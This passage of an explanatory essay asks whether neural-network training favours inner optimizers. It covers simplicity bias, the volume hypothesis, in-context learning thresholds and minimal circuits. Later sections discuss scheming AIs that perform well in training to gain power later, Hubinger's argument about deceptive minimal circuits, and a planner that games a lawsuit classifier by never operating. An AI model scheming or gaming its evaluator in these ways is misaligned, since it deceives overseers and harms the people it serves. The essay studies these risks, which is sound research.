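Joar Skalse and Vladimir Mikulik co-wrote both this proof and the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues that defined inner optimizers. One of the 2019 paper's arguments for expecting inner optimizers assumes that networks tend to fit training data with simple functions, and it cites 2018 work by Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis for this claim. But most of the evidence in the 2018 paper comes from random networks, and that evidence supports a claim about training only if training finds functions about as often as random sampling does.

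### Does training follow the map?

Suppose three functions turn up in 1%, 0.01% and 5% of random networks, and only the first two fit the training data. If we discard every network that doesn't fit, the first function accounts for 99% of those that remain. In general, for a function $f$ that fits a training set $S$,

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(f)$ is the share of random networks that compute $f$ and $P(S)$ is the share that fit the data. This is Bayes' rule, so researchers call the procedure Bayesian sampling. It is the network version of picking at random from the encodings that pass a test.

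Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared these probabilities with what training finds. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the usual form of gradient descent and estimates each update from a small batch of examples. The tasks were to sort images, film reviews or radar signals into two classes. In each experiment they trained between ten thousand and a million networks from different random starting weights, stopped training each network when it made no errors on the training set, and recorded how it labelled a separate test set. They counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same test labels. They estimated the sampling probabilities with a formula that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

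The two sets of probabilities agreed closely. Among the functions that fit the training data, the sampling probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training nearly always found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the map is the main reason networks generalize, and that the training algorithm has a second-order effect.

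*Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021), from Louis's group, connects this result to the "arrival of the frequent", Schaper and Louis's finding that evolution often settles on a common phenotype because a rarer and fitter one has not yet appeared. In neural networks, each function has a basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training ends at that function. Functions that take up vastly more of the weight space than others should usually have larger basins too, so training is likely to reach them first.

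However, when probabilities differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, a training algorithm could favour some functions by a factor of ten and the two sets would still appear to agree. A factor of ten could determine whether training is likely to produce an inner optimizer. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 encodings that pass a test are inner optimizers. If a training algorithm were ten times as likely to find each of those 100 as each of the other 900, the chance of finding an inner optimizer would rise from 10% to 53%.

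A correlation also leaves open whether the map makes trained networks generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by changing the map. They used networks whose units apply tanh, a smooth squashing function, instead of ReLU. In these networks, drawing the random weights from a wider distribution weakens the bias towards simple functions. The team trained networks with either a strong or a weak bias on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias made many more errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

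The change affected training as well as the map, because training starts from the random weights. Even so, the experiment shows how strong a bias toward simple functions has to be to offset the greater number of complex ones. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the networks with the strong bias, each function's probability roughly halves with each extra bit, so the two effects cancel and the network is about equally likely to produce a simple function or a complex one. Mingard and colleagues estimate that in the networks with the weakest bias, the simplest functions were still $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function. Those networks nearly always produced complex functions anyway, because there are so many more of them.

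### What random guessing cannot do

Critics have tested the role of training by replacing it with guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. If the map is the main reason trained networks generalize, networks found this way should generalize about as well. This idea is called the *volume hypothesis* because it attributes generalization to how much of the weight space good solutions fill.

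Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared trained and guessed networks using few training examples. Making the networks wider improved the trained ones but not the guessed ones, so they attribute that benefit to SGD. Making the networks deeper harmed both about equally, which suggests that the harm comes from the architecture.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, then proved that guess and check does worse than gradient descent in one setting. The task is to reconstruct a large table of numbers with a simple underlying pattern from a few measurements. The network represents the table as a product of several weight matrices. As these matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. In the simplest version of the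 network, widening the matrices makes each entry of the table a sum of many random terms. The entries become nearly independent, so fitting some of them reveals almost nothing about the rest. Gradient descent still finds the pattern. But they also proved, under narrower assumptions, that guess and check becomes perfect as the network gets deeper.

Some experiments on larger training sets had supported the volume hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested whether the amount of data explains the conflict. They studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, trained to recognize handwritten digits or clothing. Guess and check would take far too long for hundreds of images, so they used a method from statistical physics. It changes a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy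 that it has already visited often. It then uses the strength of the steering needed to estimate how many weight settings give each combination.

Full-batch gradient descent beat the typical random fit by 21 to 30 percentage points of test accuracy with 30 training images, and by 5 to 14 points with 600. In one of the six comparisons, though, the gap widened again between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

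The results support a narrower conclusion. A gap in accuracy tends to shrink as both methods approach a perfect score, so the ratio of their errors is also informative. For the basic network on clothing, the typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 1.4 times as many with 600. But on digits, the ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.2, so by this measure gradient descent's advantage grew with more data. These networks are also unusual because each weight can take only two values.

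Both sides could be largely right. The map makes almost all functions so rare that training hardly ever finds them, and the training algorithm affects which of the rest it reaches. The algorithm could determine whether training finds an inner optimizer or a heuristic policy if the two take up similar amounts of the weight space, but the map probably determines this if one takes up billions of times more.

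### What changes the bias

The bias differs between networks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, varied the activation function, the rule each unit applies to its total. They replaced ReLU with functions whose shapes an outer training loop had adjusted to help newly initialized networks perform well on held-out data. This resembles changing which RNA letters can pair, because it alters what each encoding produces but not the task.

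For classifying images, the outer loop found almost nothing better than ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it ended with a slightly smoother version that many practitioners already use. But when the task was to predict a number on a continuous scale from the same images, the new rules clearly helped, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. The new rules also helped on tables of data. Across 16 such datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method that splits the data by a series of yes-or-no questions, while networks with the new rules did about as well as the trees. In a table, a small change such as Friday to Saturday can change the right answer abruptly, and ReLU networks are biased against such jumps.

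In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied larger models that OpenAI had trained to match images with text. After further training on specific tasks, versions with a stronger simplicity bias performed better on images unlike those in the training set, while versions with a weaker bias better resisted attacks in which someone makes tiny changes to an image to mislead the model.

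The amount of data also affects which solution training prefers. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe learning as an attempt to write down the training data as briefly as possible. The description has two parts, the model and whatever corrections the data need once the model has made its predictions. On this account, training on $N$ examples selects the model $p$ with the smallest total

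$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost.

For example, suppose a network has to distinguish water birds from land birds, and most of the photographs of water birds show water in the background. A model that uses only the background might take 100 bits to describe and need 0.5 extra bits per photograph. One that uses the bird itself might take 600 bits to describe and need 0.1 extra bits per photograph. The bird model has the smaller total only when there are more than 1,250 photographs.

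More data can also favour a feature people don't want. If photographs contain complicated clues about where they were taken, a model that uses those clues may predict the training labels best but fail on photographs from somewhere new. With enough data, that model's better predictions would outweigh its longer description. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with added colours and watermarks, and report that the features the networks relied on changed with the amount of data as predicted.

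This complicates any argument that simplicity bias will favour one kind of inner system. Whether training produces the simpler of two systems depends on how much better the more complex one predicts and on the number of training examples.

### Measuring neutral volume

Counting identical functions works when a function is a short list of answers. In most networks the outputs vary continuously, so almost any change to the weights alters the function slightly. Researchers can instead measure the volume of the region around a solution in weight space where networks perform almost equally well. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) tests a version of the volume hypothesis in which the relative volumes of these regions are the main influence, apart from the loss itself, on which networks training produces.

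*Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how this volume behaves. Take a minimum of the loss and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of it. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor that is sometimes present. The exponent $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*. A smaller $\lambda$ means a larger volume.

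If a network has a single weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$, the loss is below $\varepsilon$ when $w$ is between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. That range has length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. Each further weight that adds its own squared term to the loss raises $\lambda$ by another 1/2. A weight that adds a $w^4$ term instead raises it by only 1/4, and a weight that has no effect on the loss doesn't raise it at all. So $\lambda$ is roughly half the number of weights that must be set precisely to keep the loss low, with weights that only need to be approximately right counting for less.

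Suppose one solution has $\lambda = 5$, another has $\lambda = 8$, and they are otherwise equal. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, their volumes are proportional to $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-16}$, so the $\lambda = 5$ solution fills a million times as much of the weight space. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, it fills a trillion times as much.

A better fit can outweigh this advantage. In Bayesian sampling with $n$ examples, the total probability near a minimum with average loss $L$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. If the $\lambda = 8$ solution has an average loss 0.01 lower than the other, it becomes more probable after about 2,300 examples. Marty and colleagues describe much the same trade-off between simplicity and fit, with $\lambda$ here as the measure of simplicity.

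*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a type of solution can take up a lot of the weight space even if the volume around each of its minima is small, as long as there are enough of them. An estimate for inner optimizers would therefore have to add up the volume of every region of weight space where one occurs, not just the volume around one minimum. The formula describes sampling, so gradient descent could still reach a small region if its path led there.

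### One function, many algorithms

Like the studies of RNA and small programs, nearly all of these experiments count outputs, not the algorithms that produce them. The close match in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, for example, is between labels, so it does not show that a trained network and a randomly sampled one with the same labels work the same way internally.

*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) describes a case where training and sampling clearly favoured different internals despite similar test scores. The task was modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. One set of networks came from a physics-based method that samples typical solutions, and the other from AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent. Both generalized well. The networks then had to memorize some new data with wrong answers. Afterwards, the sampled networks still scored about 95% on the original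 task, while the trained ones had dropped to about 75%. The sampled networks' weights also used more independent directions. Both kinds of network may still have been running the same algorithm, with more redundancy in the sampled ones.

The learning coefficient comes closer to what we need, because it depends on the weights, not just the function. Consider a tiny network that computes $ab^2x$ from an input $x$, where $a$ and $b$ are its weights and the correct output is always 0. If only $a$ is 0, the output is correct, and the squared error grows as $a^2$ when $a$ moves away from 0, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If only $b$ is 0, the output is also correct, but the error grows as $b^4$ and $\lambda$ is 1/4. The two solutions compute the same function, but the second fills more of the weight space. A similar difference could exist between an inner optimizer and a heuristic policy that behave identically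 in training. However, researchers could not tell from $\lambda$ which of the two was the optimizer, so they would first have to identify the algorithms by other means.

A simple algorithm can also look complex when complexity is measured from its outputs. A program that solves mazes by searching can be short, but its solutions to a thousand mazes would be a long, irregular list of turns. A compression method that detects only repeated patterns would give that list a high complexity score. The 2018 experiment shows that random networks favour functions whose list of answers compresses easily, which is different from favouring functions that a short search program can compute.

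## Is an inner optimizer the simple solution?

Hubinger and colleagues argued that a bias towards simplicity could favour inner optimizers, because a short search program can replace a long list of answers. In their example, a network has to output the path through one long maze. Suppose the path passes 10,000 junctions, each with two ways on. A list of the correct turns takes 10,000 bits, while a program that explores the maze and backs out of dead ends might take 1,000. An outer search that prefers short descriptions would favour the search program, which could also solve any other maze, even though training included only one.

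The saving is greatest when situations differ in their details but share a structure. For example, there are too many chess positions to list, but looking ahead along promising moves works for all of them. A network learning random labels gains nothing, because no program that produces the labels is much shorter than a list of them.

However, a general method doesn't have to search. In a flat maze with its entrance and exit on the outer edge, anyone who keeps one hand on the wall will reach the exit. This rule is shorter than the search program and never compares two paths, although it wastes steps in dead ends. If training rewards any path to the exit, a preference for short programs favours the wall rule. Search is favoured only if training also requires a short path.

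### Why variety might favour inner search

Another of the 2019 arguments, which does not rely on simplicity, is that outer search has to spread its effort over every situation the system might meet, whereas an inner optimizer can put all its effort into the current one. Hubinger and colleagues measure this effort in bits. Each bit halves the number of remaining candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits.

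Suppose there are $N$ types of task and each needs its own policy. Outer search has a budget of $P$ bits. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building an inner optimizer that contributes $x$ bits to whatever task it faces. The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into tuning fixed rules, with an equal share for each type of task. Each task then receives a total of

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x,$$

and the model assumes that outer search finds the $x$ that makes this total as large as possible.

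If $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = 10x$, each bit of inner optimization takes ten bits to build. With five types of task, each task gets a total of $200 - x$ bits, so the best choice is no inner optimization, which gives every task 200 bits of tuning. With 50 types, the total is $20 + 0.8x$, so the best choice is to use the whole budget on the inner optimizer, which reaches $x = 100$ and gives each task 100 bits instead of 20. The best choice switches at ten types, where the total is 100 whatever the value of $x$.

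The result depends heavily on the assumption that every type of task needs a completely different policy. If 50 types of maze need only five policies between them, outer search can share its tuning across types and $N$ is effectively 5. The result also assumes that the amount of optimization needed to build the inner optimizer does not grow with $N$. Hubinger and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that optimization is a general procedure that looks much the same in every environment. If the amount needed were $2Nx$ instead ($10x$ for five types), the total would be $1{,}000/N - x$, so any inner optimization would lower it.

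The model also ignores the computation that inner optimization uses, except by setting an upper limit on $x$. If each bit of inner optimization displaced half a bit of other useful computation, the switch would happen at 20 types instead of 10, and if it displaced a whole bit, the switch would never happen. A limit on computing power also changes the outcome. With 50 types and a maximum $x$ of 20, the best system combines 20 bits of inner optimization with 16 bits of tuning.

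Finally, the model ignores reachability by assuming that outer search can always find the best design.

### Do networks switch as tasks multiply?

Researchers have tested the general prediction by training networks on more and more tasks and checking whether they store solutions or work them out from examples in their input. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They made every task from the same images of handwritten digits. Each task had its own fixed way of scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels, so the right answer for a scrambled 3 might be 7. The network saw a series of labeled images from one task and predicted the label of each new image.

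Networks trained on few tasks memorized them and did not improve as they saw more examples. With more tasks, networks used the examples to identify which training task they were facing. They improved on tasks they had never seen only when trained on at least 8,192 tasks. After 99 examples, such a network correctly labelled 74% of digits and 62% of clothing images, although its training included no clothing. Gradient descent, given the same examples one by one, reached 70% and 51%.

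Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a threshold in a simpler setting in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers that determined how eight inputs combined into one output, with some noise. The network saw up to 16 examples and had to predict further outputs. The best method for the training tasks is to remember all the hidden lists and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. For new tasks, it is ridge regression, a standard way to estimate the hidden list directly from the examples.

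More training on each task moved the networks towards the memorizing method when there were 16,384 tasks or fewer. When there were 32,768 or more, it moved them towards ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss. This looks like a bias towards the general method.

Network size had opposite effects in the two studies. Kirsch and colleagues found that networks had to be large to learn new tasks from examples. Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging a small network raised the threshold, presumably because it could memorize more tasks. Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated both effects, reasoning that a larger network can represent more algorithms but is under less pressure to compress.

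Later studies found similar patterns. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the transition persists when the training tasks have more structure. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds that continued training worsens performance on new tasks when there are few training tasks and improves it when there are many. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) finds that more training tasks narrow the performance gap between familiar and new tasks.

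Longer training can also reverse the switch. In three settings, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) found that networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks first learned the general method and later replaced it with the memorizing one. They explain this by much the same trade-off between simplicity and fit that Marty and colleagues describe. The general method is simpler, but the memorizing one fits the training tasks better, and fit counts for more as training continues.

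Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculated how much data each solution needs. Their training documents come from $N$ topics, and each topic is a fixed set of probabilities for $K$ different words. A network can learn the probabilities for every topic and then recognize the topic of a new document. This means estimating about $NK$ numbers, which takes roughly $NK$ words of training text. Alternatively, the network can ignore the topics and count. If a word has appeared $c$ times among the first $t$ words of a document, the estimated probability that it comes next is

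$$\frac{c+1}{t+K}.$$

With four possible words and a document that begins A, A, B, the estimate for another A is 3/7.

Learning the counting rule takes about $K^2/2G$ words of training text, where $K$ is the number of different words and $G$ is how much the rule lowers the loss compared with uniform guessing. The formula does not include the number of topics, which fits the 2019 assumption that the resources a general method needs do not depend on $N$. With 32 different words and a $G$ of 0.2, the counting rule takes about 2,600 words to learn. Learning the topics takes about 16,000 words for 512 topics and 160,000 for 5,120. Cagnetta and Christensen's transformers learned to count first, then lost the ability once they had enough text to learn the topics. They conclude that transformers will inevitably lose this ability unless something limits network size or training time.

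The 2019 model does not predict the reversal. In the example above, the switch still happens at ten types when the budget $P$ rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Limiting $x$ brings the model closer to these results, because once $x$ reaches its limit, any further budget must go into tuning. With 50 types and a maximum $x$ of 20, the larger budget raises the tuning for each task from 16 bits to 196.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that a network's limited size can prevent the reversal. They trained small transformers on sequences of ten symbols, where each task was a set of probabilities for which symbol follows which. With fewer than about 94 tasks, the networks memorized them. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, they learned a general method first and memorized the tasks later. Gibson and colleagues estimate that with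 more tasks than that, a network of this size cannot store them and keeps the general method.

The lower threshold depended on how quickly the network learned each of the two solutions. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. Telling the network which task it was facing made memorizing easier and raised the threshold tenfold. Near 94 tasks, some random seeds led to one solution and some to the other. Training therefore does not always produce the simpler or better solution, because the one that forms first can keep the other from developing.

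All these results support the prediction that as the number of tasks grows, solutions computed from the input replace stored ones. But the general methods in the last three settings don't need search. Ridge regression is a formula, the counting rule is a fraction, and the circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced finds earlier appearances of the current symbol and averages what came next. So a varied environment can favour learning from the input without favouring an inner optimizer.

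### Short programs can run for a long time

One way to sort a list is to shuffle it until it is in order. The program is very short, but for 20 items it needs about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ shuffles on average. A preference for short programs favours search most strongly when computing time is unlimited, which it is not for a neural network.

A designer usually fixes the number of layers and operations before training starts, so every setting of the weights takes about the same amount of computation to run. If a network has a million operations for each move in a game, and a rough evaluation of one move takes 50,000, it can compare 20 moves or use all the operations for one well-tuned judgement. The comparison would have shorter source code, but that is no reason to expect gradient descent to produce it instead of the single judgement.

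Loops create a further difficulty. In source code, a loop of 100 steps takes hardly more space than one step. A network that passes information through each layer once needs separate weights for every step, and training has to form each copy separately. A transformer applies the same weights to every word in its input, but in parallel, so the result of one application cannot feed into the next within the same layer. Recurrent networks can reuse their weights in sequence. A language model that writes out its reasoning can too, because each word it writes becomes part of its next input.

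This objection is weaker where fixed rules have few regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. It also applies less to evolution, because a genome is far smaller than the brain it helps build.

The main reply is that search can work without trying complete plans one after another. Someone planning a shopping trip might first look for a free hour, which rules out most plans at once, and then choose a shop near where they will be. Many problems can be searched in a similar way, by ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem, and using its answer as a guide. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, so a program can start with the corridors that lead closest to the exit. Straight-line distance is useful for any destination, so a system can use the same guide for many goals.

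A search procedure can also call itself. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program may first need a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which the same procedure can find if it accepts any start and destination. A network could store a separate route for each of the 380 possible journeys between 20 cities, or store one map and one search procedure.

These points weaken the objection that search takes too much computation, because a well-guided search considers few candidates. But the saving from reusing one procedure is available only to systems that can feed their results back into it. As the guide improves, the search has fewer candidates to compare, until the system differs little from a heuristic policy.

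### Could the smallest circuit contain a search?

Outer search could also favour systems that compute as little as possible. Hubinger and colleagues expected this to work against inner optimizers, because outer search could do the searching in advance and store the results. They conjectured that, of all the circuits that solve a problem, the one with the fewest gates is never an inner optimizer, and neither is the one with the fewest layers. A circuit here is an arrangement of logic gates, such as AND and OR, without loops.

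For one fixed maze the conjecture is clearly right, since a circuit can output the turns without computing anything. It is less plausible when the input varies. For example, a circuit might receive the lengths of the 45 roads between ten towns, each written in eight bits, and output the shortest route between two of the towns. It would have $2^{360}$, or about $10^{108}$, possible inputs, far too many for a table of answers. Familiar compact methods build the route by comparing partial routes and keeping the shorter ones, which is arguably a search.

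Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* examines whether penalizing computation would rule out systems that behave well in training and harmfully elsewhere, since such systems seem to waste gates on checking whether training is over. Hubinger argues that it would not if the smallest circuit for a family of tasks works by learning a policy for each task and then running it, and the policy it learns for at least one task is deceptive. The argument combines the family into a single task that begins by picking one of the original tasks at random. The smallest circuit for the combined task has to meet the same standard of average performance, so it is the same circuit, and it behaves deceptively on some inputs.

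One commenter noted that the proof uses no property of deception and does not require the circuit to search. The same proof would extend almost any property from the family to the combined task, so it gives no independent reason to expect deception. Another commenter asked why the smallest circuit would learn a policy when it could contain the finished policy from the start. Hubinger replied that stored answers take more space with every new task, while a learning procedure stays the same size. The second commenter still thought that a combination of good heuristics might be smaller. If Hubinger's premise is right, though, the smallest circuit for some problems does search over policies, and the 2019 conjecture is false.

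### Three meanings of "simple"

Much of this disagreement arises because "simple" can mean that a system has a short description, fills a large volume of weight space, or requires little computation. Suppose a search repeats one step 100 times, and that step needs 500 precisely set weights. A heuristic policy for the same task needs 10,000 precisely set weights and uses each once.

| Meaning of "simple" | Search | Heuristic policy | Simpler system |
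|---|---|---|---|
| Short description, with loops allowed | 500 weights | 10,000 weights | Search |
| Large parameter volume, in a network that reuses weights | 500 weights | 10,000 weights | Search |
| Large parameter volume, with separate weights for each step | 50,000 weights | 10,000 weights | Heuristic policy |
| Few computing steps | 50,000 operations | 10,000 operations | Heuristic policy |

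A system that needs fewer precisely set weights generally occupies a larger volume of parameter space. Parameter volume can therefore favour either system, depending on whether the network can reuse its weights. The task also matters. If the heuristic policy needed a million weights, search would be simpler in every row.

Of the three, parameter volume is most closely connected to what training finds, although the path training takes also matters. The 2019 maze argument is about description length, so it applies to a neural network only if a short description also gives the system a large parameter volume.

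### Counting goals

The same ambiguity affects a dispute about *scheming*, in which an AI performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer would be a particularly worrying kind of inner optimizer. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considered an AI that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. He put the probability that such an AI would be scheming at about 25% if developers trained it with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

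Suppose training rewards an AI for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer performs well only if it wants something closely tied to coins or to the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness in the distant future, since any of these could give it a reason to collect coins for now. Many more goals would therefore lead to good performance with scheming than without it. The *counting argument* is that training will probably produce a schemer for this reason.

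Carlsmith doubts this conclusion follows. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat at a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Training might likewise favour non-schemers as a class. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version of the argument, which holds that training could produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility is worth taking seriously unless there is a good reason to rule it out.

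In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope reject both versions. They construct a parallel argument with a false conclusion, about a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, and almost all the functions that fit the examples fail on most of the others. Counting these functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but such networks generalize.

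Counting every function equally is a mistake, because some functions fill vastly more of the weight space than others. Counting weight settings instead can correctly predict that networks often generalize. The same kind of count might favour schemers or non-schemers, depending on how much of the weight space each fills.

The answer depends on whether a non-schemer's goal takes more bits to specify than the extra machinery a schemer needs to work out when cooperation serves its goal. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose each extra bit needed to specify a system halves its volume in weight space. Suppose also that specifying a suitable goal for a non-schemer takes 15 bits, while a schemer can have almost any goal, so its goal takes none. If the schemer's extra machinery takes 20 bits, non-schemers fill $2^5$, or 32, times as much of the weight space. If it takes only ten bits, schemers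 fill 32 times as much.

Carlsmith suggests that a schemer may save few bits on its goal, because schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of things such as honesty, human values and reward. A schemer can save bits only on selecting which concept guides its behaviour. But an AI that already plans well might need little extra machinery to scheme.

Belrose and Pope also object to counting goals at all, because it assumes that a system's goal could change while the rest of the system stays the same. They expect training to produce a collection of heuristics instead, because keeping a system ready to pursue any goal means storing information that is useless for its actual task. This contradicts the claim that a search procedure saves space by accepting many goals. An inner optimizer does represent its objective separately from the options it compares, so the objection partly depends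 on whether training produces inner optimizers.

Even a system that searches internally for ways to meet an explicit objective might not scheme to achieve it. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, leaving the patient untreated. But it would not necessarily plan to hack the classifier or blackmail the hospital, because there is no reason to expect a classifier trained on ordinary medical plans to give such actions the best scores.

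*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later post, gives the general form of a counting argument, which is that if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Engineers have a strong reason to expect networks that don't overfit, because they can test networks on new examples and abandon methods that fail. A schemer would try to pass the corresponding tests, so success against overfitting is weak evidence that developers could select against scheming in the same way.

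Schemers are at a disadvantage because they need extra computing steps to reason about when to cooperate as well as how to do the task. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, but suspects that both may be too small to matter. Belrose and Pope argue that scheming needs chains of reasoning that are hard to fit into a network that behaves like a collection of shallow networks. Their argument applies to a single pass through the network, but a model that writes out its reasoning can use many passes. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure so that they have to reason in text that people can read, which could make scheming hurt their performance more.

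## Does the encoding decide whether evolution produces learners?

A preference for short descriptions should matter most when outer search works on an encoding much smaller than the system it builds. Human DNA is such an encoding. Khan and Venkatesan, in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, put the genome at 3.2 billion base pairs and the brain at 86 billion neurons connected by about 100 trillion synapses. Each base pair holds two bits, so the genome holds about 6.4 billion bits. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing where every synapse leads would take about $3.6 \times 10^{15}$ bits, more than half a million times what the genome can hold.

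Some animals have genomes large enough to list every connection between their neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing which neuron each connection leads to would take about 58,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million.

The human genome is an *information bottleneck*. It is too small to list the brain's connections one by one, so it has to encode rules for growing them. A rule that connects each cell in one layer to the nearest cells in the next can create billions of synapses. This size limit may not be tight, since much of human DNA has no known function and evolution could apparently have used more of it for wiring. But even a genome ten times as large would be more than 50,000 times too small for the full list.

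### Selection within a lifetime

Antibodies, the proteins that attach to viruses and other invaders, pose the same problem. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes but can make trillions of different antibodies. B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, cut and rejoin their own DNA as they develop. For one half of the antibody, each cell joins one segment from each of three sets, which contain about 40, 23 and 6 segments. This gives about 5,500 combinations, and the other half has about 320. About 150 segments therefore give nearly 1.8 million antibodies, and random DNA letters added at the joins raise the number into the trillions.

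If a B cell's antibody fits an invader, the cell multiplies. Its antibody genes then mutate at about one letter in a thousand per division, roughly a million times the usual rate. The daughter cells compete to capture pieces of the invader. Those whose antibodies bind more tightly capture more, receive survival signals and divide again, while most of the others die. Over a few weeks, this *antibody maturation* produces antibodies that bind much more tightly than the first ones.

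Evolution has thus produced another process of variation and selection, which runs inside a single animal and can deal with viruses that none of its ancestors met. In Demski's terms, antibody maturation is selection rather than control, because it tries many candidates and keeps the best. But it involves no planning, since nothing in the body predicts how well a mutant antibody will bind before a cell makes it. Its criterion is a physical competition, which is hardly an explicitly represented objective, so it is at most a borderline case of an inner optimizer. That criterion can still differ from what evolution selects for. In people with hay fever, for example, B cells make antibodies that bind tightly to pollen, which is harmless.

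The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart describe a similar pattern in how bodies grow, which they call exploratory. The embryo makes more nerve cells than it needs, and many of those that fail to connect to a muscle die. Small blood vessels sprout towards tissue that is short of oxygen, and the ones that carry little blood wither.

Exploratory growth affects what evolution can reach. Suppose a mutation makes an animal's leg longer. If the genome fixed the position of every nerve and blood vessel, a working longer leg would need many matching mutations at the same time. With exploratory growth, the nerves and vessels extend into the longer leg without further mutations.

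### The information funnel

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that an encoding of this kind, which they call an *information funnel*, might favour inner optimizers. Evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, so the brain's structure has to be compressible. An inner optimizer is one way to compress a complex policy. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so ordinary training has no such funnel. They add that a funnel might appear if an outer process learned to design network architectures, because a single design procedure would have to work for many problems.

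In the earlier comparison, a network that cannot reuse weights needed 50,000 precisely set weights to run a search that repeats one step 100 times, five times as many as the heuristic policy needed. But if a growth rule can copy the step, the encoding needs little more than the 500 numbers for a single step, so the search has a shorter description than the heuristic policy.

However, a funnel favours anything with a short description. A brain could have a short description because its wiring is regular, even if all its behaviour is fixed at birth. It could also start with simple wiring and learn the details from experience, without searching over options. The 2019 argument holds only if compression favours search over both kinds of brain.

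It is also unclear how far the argument applies to AI. Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that developers do not train AI systems by selecting among learning processes that each start from scratch and run for billions of steps. Experiments with artificial evolution can at least test the biological half of the conjecture, because researchers can change the encoding while keeping the task the same.

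### Four lights and four levers

*On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities* (Tonelli and Mouret, 2013) describes such an experiment with a simulated Skinner box, a cage in which an animal learns which lever to press when a light comes on. With four lights and four levers, there are $4^4 = 256$ possible sets of correct answers. In one set, for example, the correct levers for lights 1 to 4 are B, C, D and A. A network had 90 trials to learn a set and received a reward or punishment signal after each. Its changeable connections returned to random strengths before it started on another set.

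During the trials, the weight of a changeable connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ shifted by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, m_i\, a_i\, a_j,$$

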